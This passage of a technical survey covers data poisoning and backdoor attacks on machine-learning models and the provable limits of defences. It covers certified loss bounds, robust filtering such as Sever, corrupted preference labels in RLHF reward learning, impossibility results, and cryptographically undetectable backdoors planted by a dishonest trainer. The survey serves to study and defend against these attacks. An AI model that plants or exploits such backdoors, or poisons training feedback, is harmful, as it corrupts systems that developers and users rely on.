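The experiments covered two image tasks and two text tasks. The image tasks were MNIST-1-7, which involves telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and Dogfish, which involves telling photographs of dogs from photographs of fish. An existing neural network had turned each Dogfish photograph into 2,048 features. The text tasks used the Enron and IMDB datasets. The table shows test errors, with a dash where Steinhardt and colleagues give no certified figure.

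| Dataset | Class averages used by the filter | Poison | Error without attack | Highest error found | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 10% |
| IMDB | True | 3% | 12% | 23% | – |
| MNIST-1-7 | From poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% | – |
| Dogfish | From poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% | – |

The bounds are close enough to the attacks to be useful on the two image tasks with the oracle, but there is a large gap between the bounds and the attacks on the text tasks. One reason is that a real email or review either contains a word or does not, while the upper bound also allows fractions of a word.

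The IMDB attack succeeded with a tenth of the poison, even against the oracle. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, worked out the best possible attack on idealised bell-shaped data. They proved that linear models resist poisoning when the classes lie far apart and vary little, and the set of permitted poison points is small. The digits nearly meet these conditions. The IMDB reviews have 89,527 word features, and the many irrelevant ones enlarge the permitted set without helping to separate positive reviews from negative ones.

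The last two rows of the table describe a filter that a developer could build. The attacker can shift the class averages, which rotates the slab until it admits examples that the oracle's filter would have rejected. With at most 5% poison, the method still gave a loss bound of 0.12 on MNIST-1-7. This figure may be too low, because Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the worst poison partly by random sampling, which could have missed it.

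### Why the bound is only approximate

The two $\approx$ signs in the derivation are assumptions. A standard theorem controls the difference between clean training loss and test loss. With 95% confidence, it is at most

$$\rho R\left(\sqrt{\frac4n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}\right)$$

for every permitted $\theta$, where $R$ is the largest size of an input. The bracket is about 0.028 for the 13,007 training examples of MNIST-1-7 and 0.076 for the 1,800 of Dogfish. A low hinge loss requires $\rho R$ to be at least about 0.9, so a rigorous version would add at least 2.5 percentage points to the 7% and nearly 7 to the 10%. If $\rho R$ were 10, the correction would dwarf the original bounds.

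No such formula exists for the other assumption, that deleting clean examples hardly changes the model. Deleting them may not be harmless, since one of the thresholds Steinhardt and colleagues suggest removes 30% of the data.

The calculation also requires the clean dataset, which a developer who suspects poisoning does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the calculation to compare defences at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, and not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

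In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) studied logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smoother convex loss. They tried to maximise its loss on the clean training data exactly, without relying on the poison's own loss. They used no filter and fixed the poison's labels in advance. They ran four versions of the optimisation on eight small datasets at four poison budgets, with an hour for each run. None of the 128 runs proved that it had found the worst attack. With their new formulation, the upper bound on the loss was between 4.2% and 78.3% above the loss from the best attack found. Damaging attacks were much easier to find. On a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes, a fifth of a second of computing produced an attack with 5% poison that cut test accuracy by 13 percentage points.

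Swapping the minimum and maximum avoids most of this computation. The swap loosens the bound only slightly in the convex setting of Steinhardt and colleagues, but it can loosen it more elsewhere. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) gives the same swap as one reason its own upper bound is sometimes far above what the best attack achieves.

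### Filtering with a guarantee when the filter sees the poison

An attacker who can shift the class averages can defeat a filter that relies on them. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain accurate when some of the data are bad, provides a filter that is harder to manipulate. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018) used this filter in their training method, *Sever*. They assume that the attacker can inspect the whole sample and replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it with any data.

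The simplest example has only one number to learn. Suppose a developer wants the average of 1,000 measurements with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker replaces 10 of them ($\varepsilon=1\%$) with some value $t$, which moves the sample mean to about $0.01t$. If $t$ is 10,000, the mean becomes about 100. But a large $t$ also increases the variance, from 1 to roughly $1+0.01t^2$.

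Suppose the developer deletes extreme values until the variance is at most 2. If all ten poisoned values remain, then $0.01t^2\le1$, so $t$ is at most 10 and the mean has moved by at most 0.1. More generally, if the clean data has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is poisoned, the remaining poisoned values can be about $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ away and shift the mean by about $\varepsilon\times\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon=\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. Increasing the poisoned fraction from 1% to 4% therefore only doubles the possible shift, to 0.2.

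Sever's filter must not delete too much of the clean data. It removes each value with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean. While the variance is well above its clean level, the poison accounts for most of the total squared distance, so each round removes more poison than clean data on average.

If the developer knows only the variance of the clean data, no other method can do much better. A sample of 990 zeros and 10 tens could be clean data from a source with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, or it could be 1,000 zeros, ten of which an attacker changed. Any estimate of the mean is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases.

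With many features, filtering by distance from the mean stops working. If each of $d$ features has a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary example is about $\sqrt d$ from the mean. An attacker can place all the poisoned examples at that same distance in one direction, which shifts the mean by $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For $d=10{,}000$ and 1% poison, the shift is 1. Along that direction, however, clean examples have a spread of only about 1, while the poisoned ones are 100 from the clean mean. A filter that checks for outliers along the direction of greatest variance will find them, and the remaining error is again about $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of features.

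Training fits this pattern because gradient descent follows the mean gradient over the examples. Sever first trains a model normally and computes the gradient of each example's loss at the trained parameters. It then scores the examples with the spectral-signature formula, using gradients in place of features. It deletes high-scoring examples, retrains, and repeats until the variance is low enough.

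### What Sever proves

The theorem assumes that, at every $\theta$, the clean gradients have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and that there are enough clean examples for their mean gradient to be close to the true one. Then, with a probability of at least 9/10, the gradient of the true expected loss at the final parameters has size at most $\gamma+O(\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon)$, where $\gamma$ is the precision of the training routine. (If the parameters have hit a boundary, the condition applies to the directions still open.)

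For a convex loss, a small gradient means that the loss is nearly as low as possible. Write $\bar f$ for the expected loss on clean data, $\theta^*$ for the best parameters and $r$ for the radius of the permitted region. Then

$$\bar f(\theta)-\bar f(\theta^*)\;\le\;\nabla\bar f(\theta)\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)\;=\;O\big((\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon+\gamma)\,r\big)$$

This bound holds for new data and every attack within the budget, and it does not require an oracle. Adding it to the loss of the best possible model gives a bound on the error of a classifier trained with the hinge loss.

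This bound is much harder to turn into a percentage than the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues, because the $O$ hides a constant and the developer has to know $\sigma$. For classification with the hinge or logistic loss, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a bound on excess loss of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ under somewhat different assumptions. With 1% of the data poisoned, $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ is about 0.32, before multiplying by the constant.

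Sever did much better than this in tests. Diakonikolas and colleagues attacked a spam filter for the Enron emails with 96 variants of the attack by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. With 1% poison, the worst error was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for simpler filters and 3% without poison. With 3% poison, it rose to 13.53%, because some poisoned emails were classified correctly and had a gradient of zero, so Sever could not detect them until it had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less for the six attacks that had withstood filtering best. The theorem does not guarantee these results, because it covers the randomised filter and the tested version deleted a fixed share of the examples in a fixed number of rounds.

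For non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, the theorem guarantees only an approximate stationary point, where the true loss is nearly flat but not necessarily low. For example, the function $(\theta^2-1)^2$ is flat at its two minima, where the loss is 0, and also at $\theta=0$, a local maximum where the loss is 1. An attacker can therefore steer training to a stationary point with high loss without violating the guarantee.

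### Attackers who watch the model learn

In the cases covered so far, the attacker poisons a dataset once, before training. When a service keeps learning from its users, an attacker can see how the model responds and choose the next example accordingly.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied logistic regression that updates after each example. They proved that limiting the size of inputs gives little protection, because the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs to bring the parameters within a distance $\delta$ of a chosen target grows only like $\log(1/\delta)$. Filters based on the class averages of clean data can prevent the attacker from ever reaching a particular target if no example that passes the filter pushes the parameters towards it. But ruling out one bad model does not bound the error, since the attacker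 may settle for another.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, bound the loss itself. At each step, the new example $z$ comes from the attacker with probability $\varepsilon$ and from the clean distribution otherwise. The attacker knows everything that has happened so far. If $\theta'$ denotes the parameters after the update, then for any function $V$ of the parameters

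$$\text{long-run average loss}\;\le\;\sup_{\theta,\,z_{\text{adv}}}\Big\{\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(\theta')\mid\theta,z_{\text{adv}}\big]-V(\theta)\Big\}$$

where $z_{\text{adv}}$ ranges over the examples the attacker may submit. In the long run, the distribution of the parameters settles down, so the average of $V(\theta')$ equals the average of $V(\theta)$. The two terms cancel, and what remains is the average loss, which cannot exceed the largest value of the expression in braces. A question about an endless sequence of attacks has become a question about the worst single step.

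Estimating a mean again shows how this works. Let the clean mean be 0, let poison lie between $-r$ and $r$, and let each update be $\theta'=(1-\alpha)\theta+\alpha z$, with squared error $\theta^2$ as the loss. Choosing $V(\theta)=\theta^2/\alpha$ gives a bound that approaches $\varepsilon^2r^2$ as the learning rate $\alpha$ shrinks. With 1% poison and $r=10$, the limiting bound corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. An attacker can cause that error by always submitting 10, and so gains nothing here by watching the learner.

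For linear classifiers with the hinge loss, Bose and colleagues use a quadratic $V$, which lets them compute the bound by convex optimisation. They tested it on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), with 1% to 5% poison. The loss under the strongest of three attacks was always below the certificate. They also used the certificates to choose learning rates and regularisation strengths that make the model harder to poison. Calculating the certificate requires the clean distribution, as with the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues. The certificate also limits only the long-run average, so the model could be much worse at a particular moment. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

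### Corrupted preferences and linear rewards

One of the experiments used HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of language-model answers. Developers train language models on such feedback, which they often collect by showing people two answers and asking which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these judgements, and the developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward. People can therefore poison the training by submitting false preferences.

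Theorists have bounded the damage by assuming that the true reward is linear, $\langle\phi,\theta\rangle$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and answer. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) presents the first methods of this kind with proofs. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, showed that under this assumption the problem reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Suppose an attacker sets a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $n$ preference labels, and the data cover every direction of feature space. Then, with probability $1-\delta$, the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

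$$C\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma\xi}+\frac{1}{\gamma\xi}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{B}+e^{-B}}$$

Here $\xi$ measures how well the data cover the least-covered direction, $B$ limits the size of the reward, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. More data shrink the second term but not the first, because the attacker controls a fixed share of the labels. Without full coverage, the first term grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$. This still improves on the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ of the 2024 work, though the 2024 bound also covers attackers who alter the answers. Zhou and colleagues also found that the earlier proof had mistakenly dropped the factor $1/\gamma$.

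For $B=5$, that factor is about 150. With $d$ features, $\xi$ is at most $1/d$, so 1% corruption makes the first term at least $1.5\,Cd$. Rewards between $-5$ and 5 cannot differ by more than 10, so if $C$ is around 1, the bound is vacuous with seven or more features.

Experiments on language models have used easier conditions. For example, *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) tests methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, after changing a random 25% of the labels. The versions designed for corruption held up better than the others, but random changes are a much weaker test than labels chosen by an attacker.

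Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extended the linear results to several interacting agents, each with its own preferences. They bounded how much the agents could gain by deviating from the learned strategies. With full coverage, the bound is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the data cover only an equilibrium and single-agent deviations from it, the bound grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The algorithms behind both bounds would take impractically long to run, so they also gave a faster one for a weaker kind of equilibrium. They kept the rewards linear partly because they knew of no corruption-robust version of maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a reward model, beyond linear models and their close relatives.

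## Why those proofs fail for deep networks, and what no defence can achieve

The proofs for linear models use properties that deep networks lack. Putting a network into the derivation by Steinhardt and colleagues shows which steps depend on those properties. The network's output $g_\theta(x)$ replaces the linear score $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ in the hinge loss. The attacker still adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned examples to $n$ clean ones, and $W$ is still the highest training loss the attacker can force on a learner who then chooses the parameters that minimise it.

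### The convex proof with a network in it

The derivation begins by replacing the test loss with the loss on the clean training data. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that overfitting can invalidate this step, and they limit the size of the parameters to prevent it. But a large network can often fit any labels, even random ones. Suppose it can, and no clean input appears with two different labels. The attacker's best strategy in $W$ is then to copy clean examples and flip their labels. The two hinge losses of such a pair add up to at least 2 whatever the network outputs, but the network can fit all the other examples perfectly. So $W$ is at most $2\varepsilon$, or 0.06 with 3% poison.

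This is true of any clean dataset, even one labelled by coin tosses. No model can predict new coin tosses, so the test error is 50%, although we would expect at most 6% from $W$. The theorem that bounded this difference for linear models does not help, because its correction grows with the model's ability to fit random labels.

The next step, adding the poison's own loss, still works because the hinge loss is never negative. But the assumption that filtering does little harm to the clean data becomes more doubtful. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features important for accuracy appear in only a few training examples, and a filter may well mistake those examples for outliers.

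The derivation also assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest loss. A network's loss can have many valleys, and gradient descent may end in any of them. Suppose the deepest valley has an average loss of 0.02, another has 0.5, and training starts on the ridge between them. A few poisoned examples could steer the first steps towards the worse valley. $W$ depends only on the deepest valley, so it would be close to 0.02 even if the model ended up with a loss of 0.5. Steinhardt and colleagues give this as the reason their upper bounds are invalid for non-convex losses. The developer can check for this problem after training by measuring the model's loss on the data received.

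Swapping the minimum and the maximum still gives an upper bound for a network, but the bound may be much looser because the loss isn't convex. Suppose the learner has only two models to choose from, and there are two possible poisoned examples. The first model has a loss of 1 on the first example and 0 on the second, and the second model has the reverse. If the attacker moves first, the best attack is to submit both examples in equal numbers, so the average loss on the poison is 0.5 whichever model the learner picks. If the attacker moves second, they submit only the example that the chosen model gets wrong, and the loss is 1. With a convex loss, the learner could also choose the average of the two models' parameters. This would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each example, so the order of moves would make no difference. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't guarantee a loss that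 low.

Computing the swapped bound also requires finding the admissible example with the highest loss. This is a small quadratic program for a linear classifier, but for a network it is another search with many local optima. If the search misses the worst example, the result is too low to be a bound.

Memorisation is the most serious of these obstacles. Better optimisation methods might find the lowest training loss and the worst example, but a memorising network's training loss would still not show how well it performs on new data.

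### What average error leaves out

Even if someone overcame all these obstacles and calculated a network's worst-case test error exactly, we would still learn little from it about targeted and backdoor attacks. Steinhardt and colleagues set out to bound only the damage from availability attacks.

A backdoor that always works raises the test error by at most $q$, the fraction of ordinary inputs that contain the trigger. If the trigger appears in one photograph in a million, the increase is at most 0.0001 percentage points, and a random test set of 10,000 photographs has a 1% chance of containing the trigger. A targeted attack may aim at a photograph that will never appear in a test set. An error bound can rule out a mistake on one input $x^*$ only if it is smaller than the probability of drawing $x^*$. Even clean models make mistakes on a few per cent of inputs, so no realistic bound is that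 small.

The developer could bound a different average, the error after adding a trigger $\tau$ to every test input:

$$\max_{D'\in T_k(D)}\ \max_{\tau}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f_{M(D')}(\tau(x))\neq y\big]$$

This gives triggered inputs their full weight, but somebody has to decide in advance which triggers to include.

### A limit on every learning method

The difficulties described so far concern one method of proof, so they do not show that deep networks are impossible to defend. An impossibility result has to cover every learning method, including ones nobody has invented.

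Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved such a result, which appeared in a journal in 1993. In their model, each training example comes from the attacker with probability $\eta$ and from the clean distribution otherwise. They showed that for almost any class of possible labellings, no learner can guarantee an error below

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

This is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. At $\eta=1\%$ it is 1.01%, and at $\eta=10\%$ it is 11.1%.

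*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a version of the proof that needs only two inputs. Input A makes up eight ninths of the clean data, and input B makes up the other ninth. The learner knows the label of A, but B could be positive or negative. Among 1,000 training examples with $\eta=10\%$, about 900 are clean, made up of 800 copies of A and 100 correctly labelled copies of B. The attacker uses the other 100 to show B with the wrong label. The learner therefore sees B labelled positive 100 times and negative 100 times, whichever label is correct. If it guesses wrong, the model misclassifies one ninth of all inputs, or 11.1%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the number of poisoned examples grows in proportion.

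The bound applies to the worst data distribution, and the error on real data can be lower. Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of 7% on handwritten 1s and 7s with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, although $\eta/(1-\eta)$ is then 30%. This is consistent with the bound because their filter used the true class averages and the digits include no input that, like B, is both common and ambiguous.

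*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) showed that a model can halve the bound by randomising its answers. In the example, tossing a coin on every B gives an error of 5.6% whichever label is right. The paper also considered an attacker who sees the whole clean dataset before choosing which fraction $\eta$ to corrupt, which is closer to someone replacing selected files. The best achievable error is then $2\eta$ for models with fixed answers and $1.5\eta$ for randomised ones.

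These limits are mild, since few developers would worry if 1% poison forced only 1% or 2% error. With enough data, a learner that returns the model with the fewest training mistakes nearly achieves the limits for fixed answers. The amount needed depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with $m$ features and an adjustable threshold have a VC dimension of $m+1$. A network that can fit every labelling of its $n$ training inputs has a VC dimension of at least $n$, so its training set is never large compared with its VC dimension.

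### When the attacker knows the test input

VC dimension matters even more if the attacker knows which input the model will face. Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2022 that the best achievable error is then proportional to $\eta d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, provided some model in the class makes no mistakes on clean data. There is a learner whose error is at most $42\eta d$ on every such distribution. On the other side, for any class with at least three different models, there is a distribution on which every learner has an error of at least

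$$\min\left(\frac{\eta d}{32},\ \frac1{100}\right)$$

Both results require enough training data for the attacker to replace at least one example.

An example shows where the factor $d$ comes from. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, the attacker can change 10 of them ($\eta=0.1\%$), and $d=101$. One common input makes up 95% of the data, and 100 rare inputs make up 0.05% each. Each rare input appears about five times in the training set, so an attacker who knows that it will be the test input can usually relabel every copy. The class can label the 101 inputs in any combination, so the learner can't infer the correct label from the other inputs. It has to guess, and is wrong half the time. Since the rare inputs make up 5% of the tests, the error is at least about 2.5%, or 25 times the poison rate. An attacker who had to choose one poisoned dataset for all tests could relabel every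 copy of only about two rare inputs.

The upper bound is vacuous for large networks. If a network can fit any labelling of its $n$ training inputs, then $d\ge n$. With one poisoned example, $\eta=1/n$, so the bound on the error, $42\eta d$, is at least 42, or 4,200%. Even a linear classifier with 100 features needs more than 4,242 training examples before the bound for one poisoned example falls below 100%.

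The theorem does not show that networks are defenceless, because its lower bound never exceeds 1%. For a network with $d\ge n$, it allows any worst-case error between 1% and 100%. The bound also applies to a distribution that Hanneke and colleagues designed to be hard, in which knowing the label of one input does not help predict the label of any other. Real data can be easier because inputs with the same label, such as photographs of dogs, resemble one another. Levine and Feizi's certificates on CIFAR-10 show that networks can do much better than the theorem guarantees.

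Targeted attacks are harder to resist when no model in the class is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues showed that, on some data distributions, an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make about twice as many mistakes as the best model in the class. Randomised learners can avoid this doubling, but *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that their best achievable excess error is proportional to $\sqrt{d\eta}$. When $d\ge n$, this expression is at least 1 even with a single poisoned example ($\eta=1/n$), so it gives large networks no useful guarantee either.

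### Spare capacity and backdoors

VC dimension measures a model class's entire capacity to fit data, including the capacity it needs for the real task. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) measured only the capacity left over. Their attacker takes examples with one label, adds a trigger that does not affect the true label, and submits them with the other label. The learner picks a model that fits the whole training set.

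They define memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of inputs absent from ordinary data that a class of models can label in any combination while still classifying ordinary data correctly. If the capacity is zero for the sets of inputs that the permitted triggers can produce, no backdoor of this kind can succeed. If it is at least one, a successful backdoor exists, and a capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once.

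If one corner pixel is black in every clean image, a linear digit classifier always multiplies that pixel's weight by zero, so the clean data do not constrain the weight. An attacker who adds examples with the pixel lit up can cause training to give it a large weight, making it a trigger without changing the model's output on any ordinary digit. In general, if the data occupy only $s$ of the $d$ available dimensions, the memorisation capacity is at least $d-s$. Manoj and Blum prove that when $d$ is much larger than $s$ and a wide enough gap separates the classes, even a random pattern will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the data. By contrast, linear classifiers have a memorisation capacity of zero when the data fill a solid convex region, because every direction affects ordinary inputs.

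The number of poisoned examples that the proof requires does not depend on the amount of clean data. A developer therefore cannot dilute the attack by collecting more clean examples, and the poisoned fraction can be arbitrarily small.

Removing the spare capacity would stop these attacks, but it may harm accuracy. Manoj and Blum cite experiments supporting the theory that models have to memorise rare examples to perform well. They calculate the spare capacity only for simple classes of models, but a network that can fit random labels presumably has plenty of it.

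The result also depends on the learner fitting all the training data, including the poison. For linear classifiers, Manoj and Blum show that limiting the size of the weights can expose the attack. If the trigger moves inputs by no more than the gap between the classes, and there is enough poison, no classifier within that limit can fit all the data with the required margin. The remaining training loss is then a sign that something is wrong.

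Manoj and Blum prove that, in their setting, learning safely without identifying the poison is no easier than filtering it out. A method that learns a classifier resistant to every permitted trigger can be turned into a filter that removes enough of the poison, and vice versa. The proof assumes that the developer knows the set of permitted triggers, that poison makes up at most a sixth to a third of the data, and that there is enough clean data. The two tasks are equivalent in the data they require, but one may still need much more computation than the other.

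### Triggers that look like natural features

Whether a filter can find the poison at all depends on what the developer knows about clean data. In the example with inputs A and B, the learner fails because two different truths produce the same dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues argue similarly that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features. In their example of cats wearing hats, an attacker may have pasted in the hats, or the owners may have dressed up their cats. If the files are identical in both cases, a detector that examines only the files must return the same result for both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

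Khaddaj and colleagues support the argument with examples, not a theorem. Besides their hats and tennis balls, they cite an earlier finding that deer antlers, which no attacker planted, are a natural trigger in CIFAR-10, because adding antlers to pictures of other things makes models more likely to classify those pictures as deer. A detector that removed every feature with this effect would also remove much of what the model needs to recognise deer.

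Robust statistics avoids the problem by assuming something about the clean data, such as a limit on its variance. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that image datasets have almost no formal description on which to base such an assumption. Defences for image models therefore make assumptions about the attack instead. For example, one defence assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones. An attacker can violate this assumption by adding the trigger to correctly labelled examples.

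The argument limits what detection can achieve, but a defence can also limit the influence of every small group of examples without deciding which ones are poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues say that Levine and Feizi's voting scheme works well if a model can reach good accuracy using only features supported by more examples than the attacker can poison. They consider this condition unrealistic for real datasets, where rare features matter. A defence that prevents a model from learning anything found in only ten examples would block the effect of ten poisoned photographs, but the model would also fail to learn a breed of dog that appears in only ten.

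### Backdoors planted by a dishonest trainer

Cryptography provides a stronger kind of indistinguishability, but for an attacker who trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can secretly sell applicants a small change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval. The bank finds nothing wrong when it measures the classifier's accuracy.

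The first construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The company adds a hidden check to the classifier, which changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, the bank cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ.

In that construction, the bank can only submit inputs and observe the answers. The second lets it inspect all the parameters and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers assume, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model. The 2022 paper proves this for two kinds of simple model, one of them a network with a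 single hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to a restricted class of deep networks. It uses a different kind of backdoor, which even tests with unlimited computing power cannot detect.

These results do not directly limit defences against data poisoning, because an honest developer, not the person poisoning the data, chooses the training code and its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, because filters such as spectral signatures exist. That evidence looks weaker now that Qi and colleagues have built poisoning attacks that get past those filters, although getting past a few filters is much easier than being undetectable in the cryptographic sense.

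### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it, but the 2022 paper found weaknesses in two simple methods. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive gradient descent. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the trigger, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that withstands it.

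In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) present a method that they prove works for some tasks. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from 1980s work on correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $27+45$ safely, a user can pick a random number, say 60, and have the program compute $27+60=87$ and $45-60=85$ (modulo 100), then add 87 and 85 to get 72. Each computation is wrong with a probability of about 15%, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a mistake very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

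The same approach can work for a classifier or another predictive model. The method runs the model on several random inputs, each of which looks like an ordinary one, and combines the predictions, so it never relies on the model's prediction for the suspicious input. A backdoored model has to be accurate on ordinary inputs to pass inspection, so most of these predictions are reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the combined prediction is then essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker created the backdoor, so the method also works against backdoors planted through poisoned data.

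But it requires a known mathematical relation between the correct answers on different inputs, and nobody has found a rule that gives the correct label of one photograph from the labels of a few random others. The 2024 paper proves its results for tasks whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function dominated by a few simple patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. It also shows that no method can provide this kind of security for every data distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

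## Guarantees about how training proceeds

Some defences come with a proof about the training run instead of the finished model. One is EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), a filter that Yang and colleagues presented in 2022. They criticised other defences for guaranteeing nothing about the model's performance, but their own theorem concerns training loss. It gives conditions under which a network can still fit its training data after the filter has removed some of that data.

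### How EPIC decides what to drop

Gradient Matching, the main attack in their tests, works by imitation. The attacker wants the model to give a photograph $x^*$ the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. Training on $x^*$ with that label would achieve this, but a mislabelled image is easy to notice. The attacker therefore makes small changes to a set $D_p$ of other, correctly labelled photographs, until their average gradient resembles the one that the mislabelled photograph would produce:

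$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x^*,y_{\text{adv}})\;\approx\;\frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Only some of the altered photographs get close enough to matter. Yang and colleagues tried different combinations to find the smallest set that made the attack succeed. In transfer learning, where the developer takes an existing network and trains only a new last layer, this set held about 90% of the poisons, compared with the 8% already mentioned for a network trained from scratch. Their explanation is that small pixel changes can rarely match the gradient of a whole network, which has millions of components, but can more often match the gradient of the last layer, which has far fewer.

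These effective poisons also stood out during training. Their gradients left the rest of their class and moved towards the target's. But each poison started from a different photograph and took a different path, so after a few epochs their gradients were unlike one another too. EPIC looks for examples isolated in this way:

1. Train on all the data for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose a fixed number of medoids, which are examples whose gradients together represent the class as well as possible.
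3. Assign every example to the medoid with the most similar gradient.
4. Drop each medoid that no other example has joined.
5. Train on the remaining data for a few epochs, then return to step 2.

The best set of medoids $S$ minimises $\sum_i\min_{j\in S}\|\nabla\ell_i-\nabla\ell_j\|$, the total distance from each example's gradient to that of its nearest medoid. Finding this set exactly would take too long, so EPIC adds medoids one at a time, each time choosing the example that reduces the total most. It also saves time by using only the gradient at the input to the last layer.

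If a class has 5,000 photographs and EPIC chooses 500 medoids, each medoid represents ten photographs on average, including itself. A photograph whose gradient resembles no other adds a large distance to the total until the algorithm makes it a medoid, and it then represents only itself. The same can happen to an unusual clean photograph, so EPIC drops some of those as well.

### The theorem

Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss on the whole training set, including the poison and everything EPIC has dropped. Training starts at $\theta_0$ and reaches $\theta_t$ after $t$ steps of gradient descent with a constant learning rate $\eta$ (a symbol that stood for the poison rate in the previous section). The theorem states that

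$$L(\theta_t)\;\le\;(1-\eta\mu)^t\,L(\theta_0)\;+\;\frac{2\rho\nabla_{\max}-\rho^2}{2\mu}$$

Here $\nabla_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the gradient during training, and $\rho$ is the most that dropping examples changes that length. The constant $\mu$ comes from an assumption called the PL* condition, which requires the gradient to be long wherever the loss is high:

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2\;\ge\;\mu L(\theta)$$

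The first term of the bound shrinks towards zero as training continues, so in the long run only the second matters. For example, with $\mu=0.1$ and $\nabla_{\max}=2$, the second term is about 0.2 when $\rho=0.01$ but 8.75 when $\rho=0.5$. A model that guesses among ten classes has a loss of only about 2.3, so the bound is informative only if EPIC hardly changes the gradient. Yang and colleagues found that the gradient of the examples EPIC kept was closer to the full gradient than that of random subsets of the same size, but they gave no estimate of $\mu$.

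The proof bounds how much each step lowers the loss. With a small enough learning rate, a step using the full gradient $g$ lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|g\|^2$. Under the PL* condition, this is at least $\eta\mu L$, so each such step removes at least a fraction $\eta\mu$ of the remaining loss. When EPIC drops examples, training follows a different gradient $g_S$, and the proof accounts for the difference by subtracting $\rho$ from the length of $g$.

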